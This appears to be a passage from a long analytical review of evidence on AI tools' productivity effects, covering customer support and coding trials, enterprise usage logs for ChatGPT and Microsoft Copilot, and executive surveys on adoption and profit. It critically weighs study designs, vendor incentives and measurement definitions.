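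*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that during outages of the assistant, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they did before they had it. This suggests they had not merely been copying its replies, though ordinary practice could explain part of the difference. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba in which the weakest fifth of support agents followed the AI's suggestions 39 per cent of the time and the strongest fifth 18 per cent. The strongest agents had less reason to follow its suggestions, and a tool can't help agents much if they ignore it.

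Customer support is also an unusually easy place to find an effect. The company already counts resolved issues, whereas the output of a policy adviser or a finance manager is hard to count. Customers often ask the same questions, which gives the model many examples to learn from and researchers thousands of similar tasks to compare.

The tool also covers most of the job. If an agent spends nearly all day in chats, working through them 14 per cent faster means almost 14 per cent more output. The office workers in the Copilot experiment spent 11.7 hours a week on email, so cutting that by 14 per cent would free only about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. They would also have to find something useful to do with that time, whereas a support agent usually has another customer waiting.

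### Coding assistants from 2022 to 2025

Programming has the most trials, and early ones reported very large gains. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked developers to write a small web server as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, finished 55.8 per cent faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, calls this the most repeated productivity figure in the literature it covers, although it came from 95 developers and a single exercise. The task suited the tool because the developers started from scratch and didn't have to understand anyone else's code.

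Zheyuan Cui and co-authors found a smaller effect on real work when they combined experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large manufacturer. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), developers with GitHub Copilot completed 26 per cent more tasks a week, with no reported loss of quality. By comparison, a developer who cut the time for every task by 55.8 per cent would complete more than twice as many. Developers also compiled their code 38 per cent more often, which could mean that they were working faster or needed more attempts.

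As in customer support, less experienced people gained more. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found in a 2025 trial that experienced developers lost time when they used AI on code they knew well. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks in open-source projects, on which the developers had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes these details.

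Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

With so few people and such a wide interval, the trial is weak evidence of the exact size of the slowdown. It is much better evidence that experienced professionals can misjudge even whether AI tools speed them up or slow them down. The trial tested tools from the first half of 2025, and results for later tools look different.

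### Coding agents

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when developers were starting to use coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI had no effect.

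The design had also stopped working, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their tasks without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who took part said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the developers' reluctance. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

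The missing tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most, so Becker and colleagues believe the true speed-up was larger, though they can't say by how much. The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls keeping important or daunting tasks out of the trial. The participant could accept that AI had slowed them down at the time, but found a slowdown much harder to believe with the models released a few months later.

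One way around the problem is to give everyone AI and compare models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a big difference between two models released in the same year. But the pilot covers only one task, which an agent can easily check by running the script, and it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

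Large companies' records cover far more people, but those people are not randomly assigned to use the tools. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft engineers who started using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026. They counted merged pull requests, which are batches of code that colleagues have approved and added to the product. Over four months, adopters merged 24 per cent more (interval 15 to 34 per cent) than forecast from the records of colleagues who used neither tool. Most engineers already had an older version of Copilot, so the increase is roughly the gain from using agents instead of assistants.

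The increase did not clearly fade during the four months. But engineers chose whether to adopt, and the forecast would be wrong if those who did also started busier projects in January. Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect, which makes such an error less likely. They also found that engineers merged 50 per cent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one. This doesn't show that the agent caused the difference, since people use a coding tool more in weeks when they have more code to write. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

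Firms can merge more code without finishing more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from a platform that tracks engineering work to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. The data covered 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
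|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30%* |
| Saved changes to code | +9%* | +20%* |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23%* |
| Finished work items | no significant change | no significant change |

*Statistically significant.

With agents, code output rose by 20 to 30 per cent, but the results rule out a rise of more than 12 per cent in finished work. Chen and Stratton checked whether each work item had simply become bigger and found no sign of it. They found that reviewers took longer, wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes, which is the bottleneck that theory predicts. A software company that set its engineers a "2×" target seems to have had the same problem, judging by the title of a 2026 case study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*.

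A gain of 5 or 10 per cent in finished software is still possible and would be worth a lot of money. The data also end in March 2026. Better agents may make fewer mistakes or do some of the reviewing, and firms may learn to organise reviews differently.

### Why people report more than researchers measure

Someone who estimates a time saving has to imagine how long the task would have taken without AI, and METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be badly wrong. In May 2026, METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The survey had 349 respondents, and METR's own research staff reported the smallest gains, according to the publisher O'Reilly. The staff presumably knew about the 2025 result and were more careful, though they may do work in which AI helps less.

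Estimates by an AI model can be too high as well. In METR (2026), a researcher had a model read 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The implied time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The researcher regards these as a soft upper bound and thinks the real productivity gain is substantially lower. People give an agent the tasks it is good at, including some they would never have done by hand.

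Estimates of time saved can also leave out time spent checking and correcting. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, checking took longer with Copilot for 30 per cent of presentations, though it took less time for half of the emails. About a fifth of the diary-keepers had noticed Copilot presenting false information as fact. Some of the checking falls on other people. When an agent helps a developer submit more code, the developer will report a saving, but the reviewer who spends an extra hour on it isn't surveyed.

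Who takes part also matters, because volunteers tend to be people who expect to benefit. At the Department for Business and Trade, volunteers made up about 70 per cent of licence holders but 82 per cent of those who returned a diary. This may not have mattered much there, since the volunteers were no more satisfied than the randomly chosen users.

Without a comparison group, a trial also can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. A team may get faster because it hired someone good, or because December is quiet. Executives have the same problem when they estimate AI's gains across their whole firm.

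The following example shows how a reported time saving can shrink. The numbers are invented, but the first two steps are in line with the British trials. Users who answer a survey report saving 30 minutes a day. Subtracting unused drafts and tasks that people did only because they had the tool halves that figure. Only 40 per cent of licence holders answer the survey, and the others save half as much time. Half of the remaining time goes into extra work, and the rest into longer breaks, an earlier finish or more careful work that nobody counts.

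| Step | Minutes per person per day | Share of a 7.5-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate by those who answered | 30 | 6.7% |
| After unused drafts and extra tasks | 15 | 3.3% |
| Average over all licence holders | 10.5 | 2.3% |
| Time that becomes extra output | 5.3 | 1.2% |

The firm's output rises by about 1.2 per cent. Like the similar gain worked out earlier, this is hard to see in the accounts, but it amounts to roughly $110 of extra work per person a month, well above the $30 cost of a seat.

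Measuring time saved also leaves out some of what users value. In the Department for Business and Trade's pilot, neurodivergent staff were significantly more likely than others to recommend Copilot. One user with a hearing disability said meetings had become less tiring because they could take a sip of water without worrying about missing something.

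## Usage records: who uses the tools and how much

Usage records cover everyone with an account for as long as the account exists, whereas trials cover only people who agreed to take part, usually for a few months. The records show that workplace use of AI has grown very fast, even at firms that bought it early. It is much less clear how many paid seats people use regularly. News sites have reported that 20 to 30 per cent of paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats are used each week, but they name no source that a reader could check.

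### What the logs record

When someone sends a prompt, the software records which account sent it, when, and how long the answer was. Vendors use these records to count active users, messages and output tokens. Customer firms can see some of this data too. Microsoft (2025) announced an export that gives them six months of weekly figures for each user, with names removed.

The logs don't record users' jobs or their employers' performance, so researchers have to add that information. For their study of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot that firms buy and manage centrally, Chatterji and colleagues sorted the job titles attached to accounts by function and seniority. They also matched accounts to listed companies, partly with a language model, and then to those companies' published financial data. A classifier assigned each message to one of 60 kinds of task, so no researcher had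 to read it. Some data are lost because many accounts have no usable job title and most customers are not listed American companies.

### Growth among ChatGPT's business customers

ChatGPT Enterprise produced seven times as many output tokens in March 2026 as in June 2025. At firms that had adopted it by June 2025, the number rose nearly fourfold, so those firms accounted for about half of the total increase and new customers for the rest.

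Growth sped up in early 2026, at the same time for firms that had adopted in different quarters. A change that reached all customers at once, such as a better model, fits this timing better than firms learning to use the tool, because with learning the earliest adopters should have sped up first. But a model that gives longer answers would also raise the token count, even if people asked the same questions.

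The adopters were not typical companies. The table compares listed American companies that had ChatGPT Enterprise with those that did not.

| Median in 2024 | Adopters | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development | $113 million | $10 million |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million |

Adopters had also spent more per employee in earlier years on research and on selling and administration, which Chatterji and colleagues treat as a rough measure of the hidden investment that AI may need. Anyone who later finds that adopters are more profitable will have to show that they weren't already more profitable before adopting. The comparison group is imperfect, because some companies in it surely use a rival's AI. Among adopters, larger firms used the product less per employee.

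The data on individual workers come from 1,764 organisations, six months after each adopted the tool. At the average firm, managers and directors made up 24 per cent of weekly active users, and early-career workers and trainees 7 per cent. The juniors who used it were the heaviest users, sending eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm. Analysts and marketing staff also sent more than average, and executives sent fewer. The 7 per cent doesn't show whether juniors are more or less likely than other staff to use the tool, because the researchers don't know what share of the firms' staff are juniors.

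In a given week, more than half of active ChatGPT users used it for some documentation or technical writing, and nearly half used it for technical digital work. Smaller but still large groups used it for research, planning, legal questions or data analysis.

OpenAI employs three of the five researchers and paid the other two as contractors. They had access to data that no outsider has, but OpenAI has an interest in showing that firms find its product useful. Even so, they write that rapid adoption should not be "equated with immediate productivity transformation". This warning does not serve OpenAI's commercial interest, which is a reason to take it seriously. The researchers did not measure what people produced with the tool.

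### What people do with Microsoft's assistant

Microsoft's logs are more relevant to AI features added to existing products than ChatGPT's are, because ChatGPT is a separate product. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of about 5.5 million sessions with Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. The researchers, all Microsoft employees, used a language model to classify what users wanted, and estimated that 82 to 89 per cent of use was for work.

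In February 2026, almost 60 per cent of prompts were for looking up information or editing existing text. Editing made up nearly a quarter of all prompts, and data analysis, including work on Excel files, made up 1.5 per cent. About a third of the information-seeking prompts concerned the user's own company. A chatbot without access to the firm's files could not easily answer these, which is some evidence that a built-in assistant offers something that a general one does not.

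The sample leaves out actions that start inside a document or an inbox, such as pressing a button in Outlook to summarise a thread, which are the purest examples of an AI feature added to an existing product. It also combines free and paid users, so it doesn't show what people do with a $30 licence.

Between June and September 2025, the share of prompts that looked up information fell from 38 to 33 per cent, and the share that improved text rose from under 22 to 28.5 per cent. Counts and colleagues see this as a sign that people are moving from using Copilot as a search engine to working with it more deeply. They may be right, but the total number of prompts was probably growing, so a smaller share need not mean fewer look-ups. If the total had doubled, look-ups would have risen from 38 to 66 for every 100 prompts made in June. It is also not obvious that polishing an email is more useful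 than finding the right contract.

Counts and colleagues used the logs to estimate roughly how much work Copilot isn't used for. They compared the activities in Copilot conversations with official data on what people in three industries do. Activities that were missing from the conversations, or too rare to count, made up an estimated 37 per cent of the work in banking, 47 per cent in consulting and 57 per cent in manufacturing. Copilot may help with less than the remaining share, since an activity counts as present even if the assistant does only a small part of it. The companies studied were also among the more active users, so the share of work done without Copilot is probably larger elsewhere.

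### Where the 20 to 30 per cent figure comes from

In early July 2026, The Information reported on a memo in which Jacob Andreou, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, told staff that the product had to "earn the right to exist". A few days later, two technology sites claimed that fewer than 4.5 per cent of Microsoft 365's business customers paid for Copilot, and that only 20 to 30 per cent of those paying customers used it in a given week. *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* (Vivek, 2026) credited the weekly figure to enterprise surveys, while *Copilot is everywhere in Windows 11, but almost nobody is paying* (Windows Latest, 2026) credited it to an "industry report" and discussed the memo separately.

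By August the attribution had changed, and IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* presented both figures as leaked numbers from the memo itself. An undated page on the smarthumain website, crediting Microsoft's own data, reports that 20 to 30 per cent of licence holders use Copilot every day and another 30 per cent use it every week. By those figures, at least half of licence holders would use Copilot each week.

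If the figure was in the memo, it presumably came from Microsoft's logs and would be the best evidence available. If it came from a survey, its value depends on whom the survey asked and what counted as use, and neither Windows Latest nor IDM explains that. The figure is also somewhat old, even if correct, because a share of 4.5 per cent matches the seat count in April, before three months of rapid growth.

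### Better evidence on active seats

The best measured figure comes from the randomised Copilot experiment. The average licence holder used the assistant in 41 per cent of weeks, so about 41 per cent of licence holders were active in a typical week. But the experiment used the much weaker models of 2023 and 2024.

Only fragmentary data is available on more recent use. Redress Compliance's *Adoption & Optimisation Guide*, updated in February 2026, describes the same pattern in every Copilot deployment the consultancy has assessed. Between 15 and 25 per cent of licence holders used it daily, 30 to 40 per cent sent a few prompts a week, and 35 to 50 per cent had used it fewer than five times in the past month or not at all. Redress Compliance helps firms negotiate with Microsoft, so it benefits if customers believe they have bought too many licences.

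An active user rate depends heavily on how "active user" is defined. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Usage Update last 30 days*, a report by ACORD, a small organisation, gives a rate of 98.9 per cent because 92 of ACORD's 93 licence holders had used Copilot at least once. It also lists how many days each person used Copilot in a 28-day period, which would normally include about 20 working days.

| Minimum use to count as "active" | Share of ACORD's licence holders |
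|---|---|
| 1 day in 28 | 99% |
| 6 days | 74% |
| 11 days | 41% |
| 16 days | 17% |
| 21 days | 2% |

These shares all come from the same 93 people, so a vendor and a critic could use the same log to argue opposite cases. Microsoft first measured its own staff's adoption of Copilot by monthly active use, then moved towards weekly and daily measures because opening a tool once a month is little evidence of how well people have adopted it.

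For weekly use of paid Copilot seats, 40 to 65 per cent seems a reasonable guess, and 20 to 30 per cent looks low. This guess rests on one old experiment and a consultancy's experience, and Microsoft could settle the question by publishing the figure. At $30 a seat per month, a customer firm pays $120 a month for each weekly user if a quarter of licence holders use the assistant, and $60 if half do.

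### Microsoft's statements on engagement

Microsoft has published several engagement claims without giving the share of seats in use. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) reports that average weekly engagement with Copilot is "on par with Outlook and Teams", but doesn't define engagement. It also reports that conversations per user nearly doubled in a year.

Microsoft's comparison with Outlook and the 20 to 30 per cent figure for weekly use could both be true if the comparison includes only people who use each product. They seem to conflict because nearly every office worker opens an email program each week. But suppose 25 of a firm's 100 licence holders use Copilot on four days a week, the other 75 never use it, and all 100 open their email program on four days a week. Copilot then matches the email program in days of use per user, but has only a quarter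 of its use when averaged across all licence holders.

Microsoft also reports that customers now take days rather than months to reach "high usage", which it defines as more than 80 per cent of users being active in a month. It doesn't say how many customers reach that level. By this definition ACORD is a high-usage customer, although a quarter of its licence holders used Copilot on five days or fewer.

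AlphaStreet's *Microsoft’s 16M Copilot Seats Milestone* interprets a tenfold rise in daily users as an increase from about 1.2 million to more than 12 million, or at least three-quarters of all seats. That can't be right if only 20 to 30 per cent of seats are active over a whole week. AlphaStreet also notes that Microsoft hasn't disclosed the active share, so the 12 million is presumably an estimate. UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* counts at least three measures of Copilot use in seven months, one of them from an outside firm. Two covered the standalone Copilot app and the third covered Microsoft 365 Copilot, so they can't be combined to show a trend.

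### Why heavy use may not mean much benefit

Low use limits what an assistant can have achieved, because an unused license saves no time. High use is harder to interpret. The juniors who send the most messages to ChatGPT may be benefiting most, as less experienced workers did in the customer support trials. They may also send more messages because their prompts are vaguer and take more attempts, or because they are less able to tell when the first answer was good enough.

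Employers and vendors can also increase use. ACORD describes near-daily use as "the target behavior", and an employee who knows that may ask Copilot for a summary they don't need. Microsoft sometimes pays for training when a customer buys many seats. The Information quotes a consultant who has seen Microsoft commit tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Training may well make the assistant more useful, but the extra prompts would appear in the logs whether or not it did.

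Recorded use is an even weaker sign of usefulness for agents, because they can run without anyone asking. Microsoft counts an agent as active if it completes at least one run on its own in 28 days. An agent that files a weekly report nobody opens would count the same as one that handles a department's purchasing.

Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't establish whether the tool caused the difference between them. Microsoft reports 9.4 per cent more revenue per head for a group of its own sales staff who used Copilot in the first half of 2024, compared with colleagues who used it little. But the busiest sellers may have the most use for it. A log of whether people kept the AI's output would be more informative. The Alibaba customer support study came close to this by recording how often staff followed the suggestions.

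### Work done on personal accounts

Company logs also miss staff who use their own AI accounts for work. Chatterji and colleagues exclude personal accounts and other vendors' tools from their data. Counts and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 27 per cent of ChatGPT use was for work. That is a share of use rather than of people, and it includes the self-employed and staff whose employer offers no AI, so it doesn't show how often people bypass a tool their firm has paid for.

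Personal chatbot use could still have a large effect on a firm's own figures. Suppose 400 of a firm's 1,000 licence holders use the company's assistant, and 300 of the other 600 use a personal chatbot for the same work. The logs would show 40 per cent of licence holders using AI, when the true share is 70 per cent. If the firm compares the 400 with the 600 to measure AI's effect, the measured difference will be too small because half of the "non-users" are using AI.

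## Executive surveys: what firms say AI has done for them

A survey of executives can cover every AI tool a firm uses, including rival products and personal accounts that don't appear in a vendor's logs. But the answers depend heavily on who responds and how the researchers word the question. Estimates of the share of firms using AI in the first half of 2026 range from under 20 per cent to nearly 90 per cent. Answers about results differ just as much. In one survey 89 per cent of executives saw no effect on productivity, while in another 90 per cent of leaders reported a positive one.

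### Who answers and which firms count

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 per cent of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The figure was 89 per cent in the consulting firm McKinsey's yearly survey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), and 69 per cent in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues.

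| Survey | Who answers | Recruitment | What counts as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | Usually someone below executive level | Official sample of American firms, unpaid | AI in any business function | 17–20% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Mostly chief executives, finance chiefs and other senior managers | Samples designed to match each country's firms | Any technology on a list | 69% |
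| Tinkoff and colleagues | People at all levels, in 97 countries | Online, method not stated | Regular use in at least one function | 89% |

Firm size explains part of the gap. The Census Bureau counts a two-person plumbing business and a national bank as one firm each, and most firms are small. Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37 per cent used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the rate at 18 per cent of all firms, but at 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

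An invented example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose a town has 80 firms with 10 employees each and 20 firms with 100 each. Ten of the small firms and eight of the large ones use AI. Those firms make up 18 per cent of the town's firms but employ 900 of its 2,800 workers, or 32 per cent. The second figure counts everyone at a firm where anybody uses AI, so the share of workers who use it themselves can be lower.

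Adoption also varies by industry. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives rates of 39.7 per cent for information companies and about 14 per cent for retailers. McKinsey's sample leans towards big organisations, since 36 per cent of its respondents work for one with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. But even the largest firms in the Census data are far below 89 per cent, so size can't fully explain the difference.

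How respondents are recruited probably matters a lot. Yotzov and colleagues had their American and British survey teams phone people first to confirm their job and company, and did not pay them. They describe McKinsey's 2025 edition as a paid internet survey and doubt that all its respondents were executives, citing earlier research in which impostors made up more than 80 per cent of some paid online samples. That research did not examine McKinsey's sample, and 552 people answered McKinsey's survey in both 2025 and 2026, which suggests that it has at least a core of regular respondents. Still, people interested in AI are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it.

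The Census rate may be too low. Yotzov and colleagues point out that the person who fills in the form may not know whether other departments use AI.

The 69 per cent figure covers much more than AI features in office software, because executives could choose from a list that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing. Only 41 per cent of firms used language models to generate text, the item on the list closest to an assistant in an email program.

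### How a change of wording nearly doubled the official rate

From September 2023 to October 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could reasonably have answered no. In November 2025 the bureau replaced those words with "any of its business functions", and the measured rate immediately rose from about 10 per cent to 17 per cent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Most of the increase came from the new wording, so the figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

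European data had suggested that the old question missed much of firms' AI use. The European Union's survey asks whether a firm uses any of eight named AI technologies for any purpose. Only 21 per cent of the firms that use AI do so in production. More use it for marketing and sales (35 per cent), organising business processes (31 per cent) or accounting (23 per cent).

The St. Louis Fed economists applied the European pattern to the American rate of 7 per cent in early 2025 and estimated use of any kind at 34 per cent. The same calculation with the October 2025 rate of 10 per cent gives about 45 per cent. The new question produced a rate of only 17 per cent, so the wording change closed about a fifth of the gap between 10 and 45 per cent.

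The economists think much of the rest comes from asking one general question instead of naming technologies. A manager who says the firm doesn't use "AI" may still report using "speech recognition". Longer Census questionnaires, which ask about more technologies or business functions, produce higher rates. American firms may also not follow the European pattern.

AI features in existing products make this problem worse. A firm whose accounting software gained an assistant in the last update may not consider itself an AI user, even if its bookkeepers use the assistant every day.

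### How 89 per cent can see no effect and the average still be positive

Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to almost 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026. Each executive described AI's effect on productivity over the previous three years by choosing one of five answers: a gain or loss of more than 5 per cent, a gain or loss of less than 5 per cent, or no impact. Ninety-one per cent chose "no impact" in the United States and Germany, as did 89 per cent in Britain and 79 per cent in Australia.

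To get an average, the researchers counted a large effect as 7.5 per cent, a small one as 2.5 per cent and no impact as zero. The result was a gain of 0.29 per cent over three years. The following invented split of 100 firms gives nearly the same figure:

(9 × 2.5 + 1 × 7.5 − 1 × 2.5 + 89 × 0) / 100 = 0.275 per cent

Nine firms had a small gain, one had a large gain and one had a small loss. The typical firm saw no effect, and a few firms accounted for the entire average effect.

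The average depends on those assigned values. If the typical small effect were 1 per cent, the average in the example would fall to about 0.16 per cent. The average could also be too low, because an executive may not notice a small gain. The firm with 1,000 office workers in the first example raised its productivity by a little under 0.4 per cent, and its finance chief could easily have answered "no impact".

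The 89 per cent also includes firms that don't use AI. If all of these firms, 31 per cent of the total, reported no impact, then so did 84 per cent of the firms that do use it (58 of the 69 in every 100). If each of those 58 had an unnoticed gain of 0.4 per cent, the average across all firms would rise from 0.29 to about 0.5 per cent. The survey is therefore good evidence that large gains were rare by the end of 2025, but it can't show whether an assistant is useless or slightly more than pays for itself.

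Some of the firms had also only just started using AI. In Britain, the share using it rose from 61 to 71 per cent during 2025, so many had used it for only a small part of the three-year period.

Light use is another likely reason for the small effect. The executives used AI for about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28 per cent didn't use it at all. About 3,000 American employees who answered the same question averaged 1.8 hours. If each hour of work with AI replaced 75 minutes of work without it, those employees would save an average of 27 minutes a week, or 1.1 per cent of a 40-hour week, and only part of that saving would turn into extra sales.

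### Perceived gains and implied gains

Most firms were also spending little. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the late-2025 survey of 734 American finance executives. The median small firm expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median large firm, with at least 500 employees, expected to spend $300,000. That came to $357 per employee at small firms and $258 at large ones. A Copilot licence at $30 a month costs $360 a year, so the typical small firm planned to spend about the price of one licence per employee.

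The productivity gains these executives perceived were larger than the gains implied by their answers on revenue and employment. Baslandze and colleagues calculated the implied gain with a simple formula:

implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

If AI raised revenue by 1 per cent and cut employment by 0.5 per cent, the implied gain is 1.5 per cent. The table breaks down the 2025 average of 0.6 per cent, and the forecasts for 2026, by firm size. Its implied gains are the average change in revenue minus the average change in employment.

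| Change due to AI | Small firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2026 (expected) | Large firms, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +0.54% | +1.04% | +1.82% | +1.83% |
| Employment | −0.01% | −0.01% | +0.08% | −0.70% |
| Implied productivity | +0.55% | +1.05% | +1.74% | +2.53% |
| Output per worker, as reported | +1.67% | +2.10% | +2.97% | +3.06% |

For 2025, the gain executives perceived was about three times the implied gain at small firms and twice the implied gain at large ones. Baslandze and colleagues argue that revenue is merely delayed, and they point out that the perceived gains for 2025 are close to the implied gains for 2026. But the 2026 figures are forecasts that the same executives made in the same questionnaire, so the match shows only that they expected revenue to catch up.

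The answer scale could also produce a gap without any delay. Executives chose from ranges such as "little to no change" and an increase of 1 to 5 per cent, which the researchers counted as zero and about 3 per cent. Suppose AI raises a firm's output per worker by 1.2 per cent and its revenue by 0.8 per cent, with no change in staff. Its executive picks the 1 to 5 per cent range for output and "little to no change" for revenue, so a real difference of 0.4 percentage points is recorded as about 3. Baslandze and colleagues got similar results when they converted the ranges to numbers in other ways, but no conversion can recover differences within a range.

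Some executives may also take "output per worker" to mean more reports and faster replies, which do not always lead to more sales. Price competition can widen the gap too.

The two surveys of executives also disagree. American firms in Yotzov and colleagues' data reported an average productivity gain of less than 0.3 per cent over three years, while the finance executives reported around 2 per cent in one year. The Atlanta Fed took part in both surveys, which took place within months of each other. The samples and answer scales differ, and Yotzov and colleagues defined productivity as the volume of sales per employee. A researcher could test how much the wording matters by giving each version of the question to half of one sample.

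### Personal gains and flat profits in McKinsey's survey

McKinsey's survey has a weaker sample, but McKinsey has repeated its main question about profit. Between 4 May and 8 June 2026, 37 per cent of 1,719 respondents said AI had contributed something to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38 to 44 per cent.

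With samples of this size, chance could hide a true change of about three points in the 37 per cent figure. The figure also counts any contribution, however small, so it could stay flat while the typical contribution grew. There is little sign of such growth among the largest contributions, since the share of respondents who attributed at least 5 per cent of EBIT to AI and called its value significant stayed at about 6 per cent.

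Not all of the other 63 per cent had measured AI's contribution and found none. Many respondents were middle managers or more junior staff, who may not know what affects their company's profit.

Tinkoff and colleagues asked only people who use AI in their work which of a list of statements described their experience, and 80 per cent said AI had improved their own productivity. This figure does not measure the size of the improvement, which people also tend to overestimate. Someone who saves ten minutes a week can truthfully agree. The 80 and the 37 per cent are easy to reconcile if most gains are small or never reach the firm's accounts.

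Results for single departments are similar. Among respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, 41 per cent reported lower costs there, mostly by 10 per cent or less. If a department accounts for 4 per cent of a firm's costs, cutting its costs by 5 per cent lowers the firm's total by only 0.2 per cent.

One respondent in five said their organisation had limited its use of AI because of operating costs, including the price of tokens. Among middle managers and junior staff, 47 per cent reported at least one negative effect from using AI, such as stress or feeling overwhelmed by the volume of its output, compared with 31 per cent of executives and senior managers.

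### Does redesigning work raise profits?

McKinsey calls the top 6 per cent "AI high performers" and advises other firms to learn from them. Nearly three-quarters of them said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of everyone else. The group contains only 92 people, but the gap is much too wide to be due to chance. The theory of hidden investment predicts a pattern like this.

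Turned round, the same numbers are less encouraging. This table is a rough reconstruction from the published shares, ignoring McKinsey's weighting by country.

| | High performers | Others | Share who are high performers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned workflows | about 69 | about 357 | 16% |
| Did not | about 23 | about 1,072 | 2% |

Respondents who reported redesigning their work were about eight times as likely to be high performers as those who did not, but five in six of the respondents who reported a redesign were not high performers. An executive who reads only that most successful firms redesigned their work could badly overestimate how likely a firm that does so is to be successful.

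The figures also do not show that redesign caused the profits. A firm that earns well from an early AI project has more money and more reason to redesign the next process. The same person reports both the redesign and the profit, so an enthusiast may exaggerate both. High performers were also twice as likely as others to have a defined process for measuring AI's impact. A firm without one might earn just as much from AI but not count as a high performer because it could not attribute 5 per cent of EBIT to AI.

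They differed in many other ways, including their leaders' commitment and the size of their AI budgets. Tinkoff and colleagues argue that these practices reinforce one another. If they do, it is even harder to tell what redesign contributes by itself.

McKinsey sells advice on reorganising companies around AI, so it gains if readers believe that redesigning workflows causes better results. In 2025, 55 per cent of high performers had redesigned workflows. McKinsey's *AI transformers versus tinkerers* counts 109 high performers among that year's respondents. Different people may have qualified each year, so the increase since then doesn't mean that the same firms did more redesigning.

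Baslandze and colleagues, who have nothing to sell, offer a partial check. Among firms investing in AI, those that rated product development as a very or extremely important reason had implied productivity gains about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025, as did those that rated reaching and serving customers that highly. Developing the workforce and improving management had no clear link to gains. These are also correlations, and they concern firms' motives rather than what firms did. But they fit a general case for reorganisation less well than they fit McKinsey's finding that high performers more often pursue growth or innovation alongside efficiency.

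### Customers who build their own software

Firms can also benefit from AI by buying less software, which reduces vendors' sales. Tinkoff and colleagues report that 32 per cent of respondents at AI-using organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. The share was 41 per cent in technology companies and nearly half among high performers.

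An AI add-on seems especially easy to skip. If a vendor charges $20 a month for a button that summarises customer records, a firm with capable programmers and access to a model might build its own in a few days. The firm would then have to maintain the tool and pay for each request, but it would record those costs under staff and computing rather than software licences.

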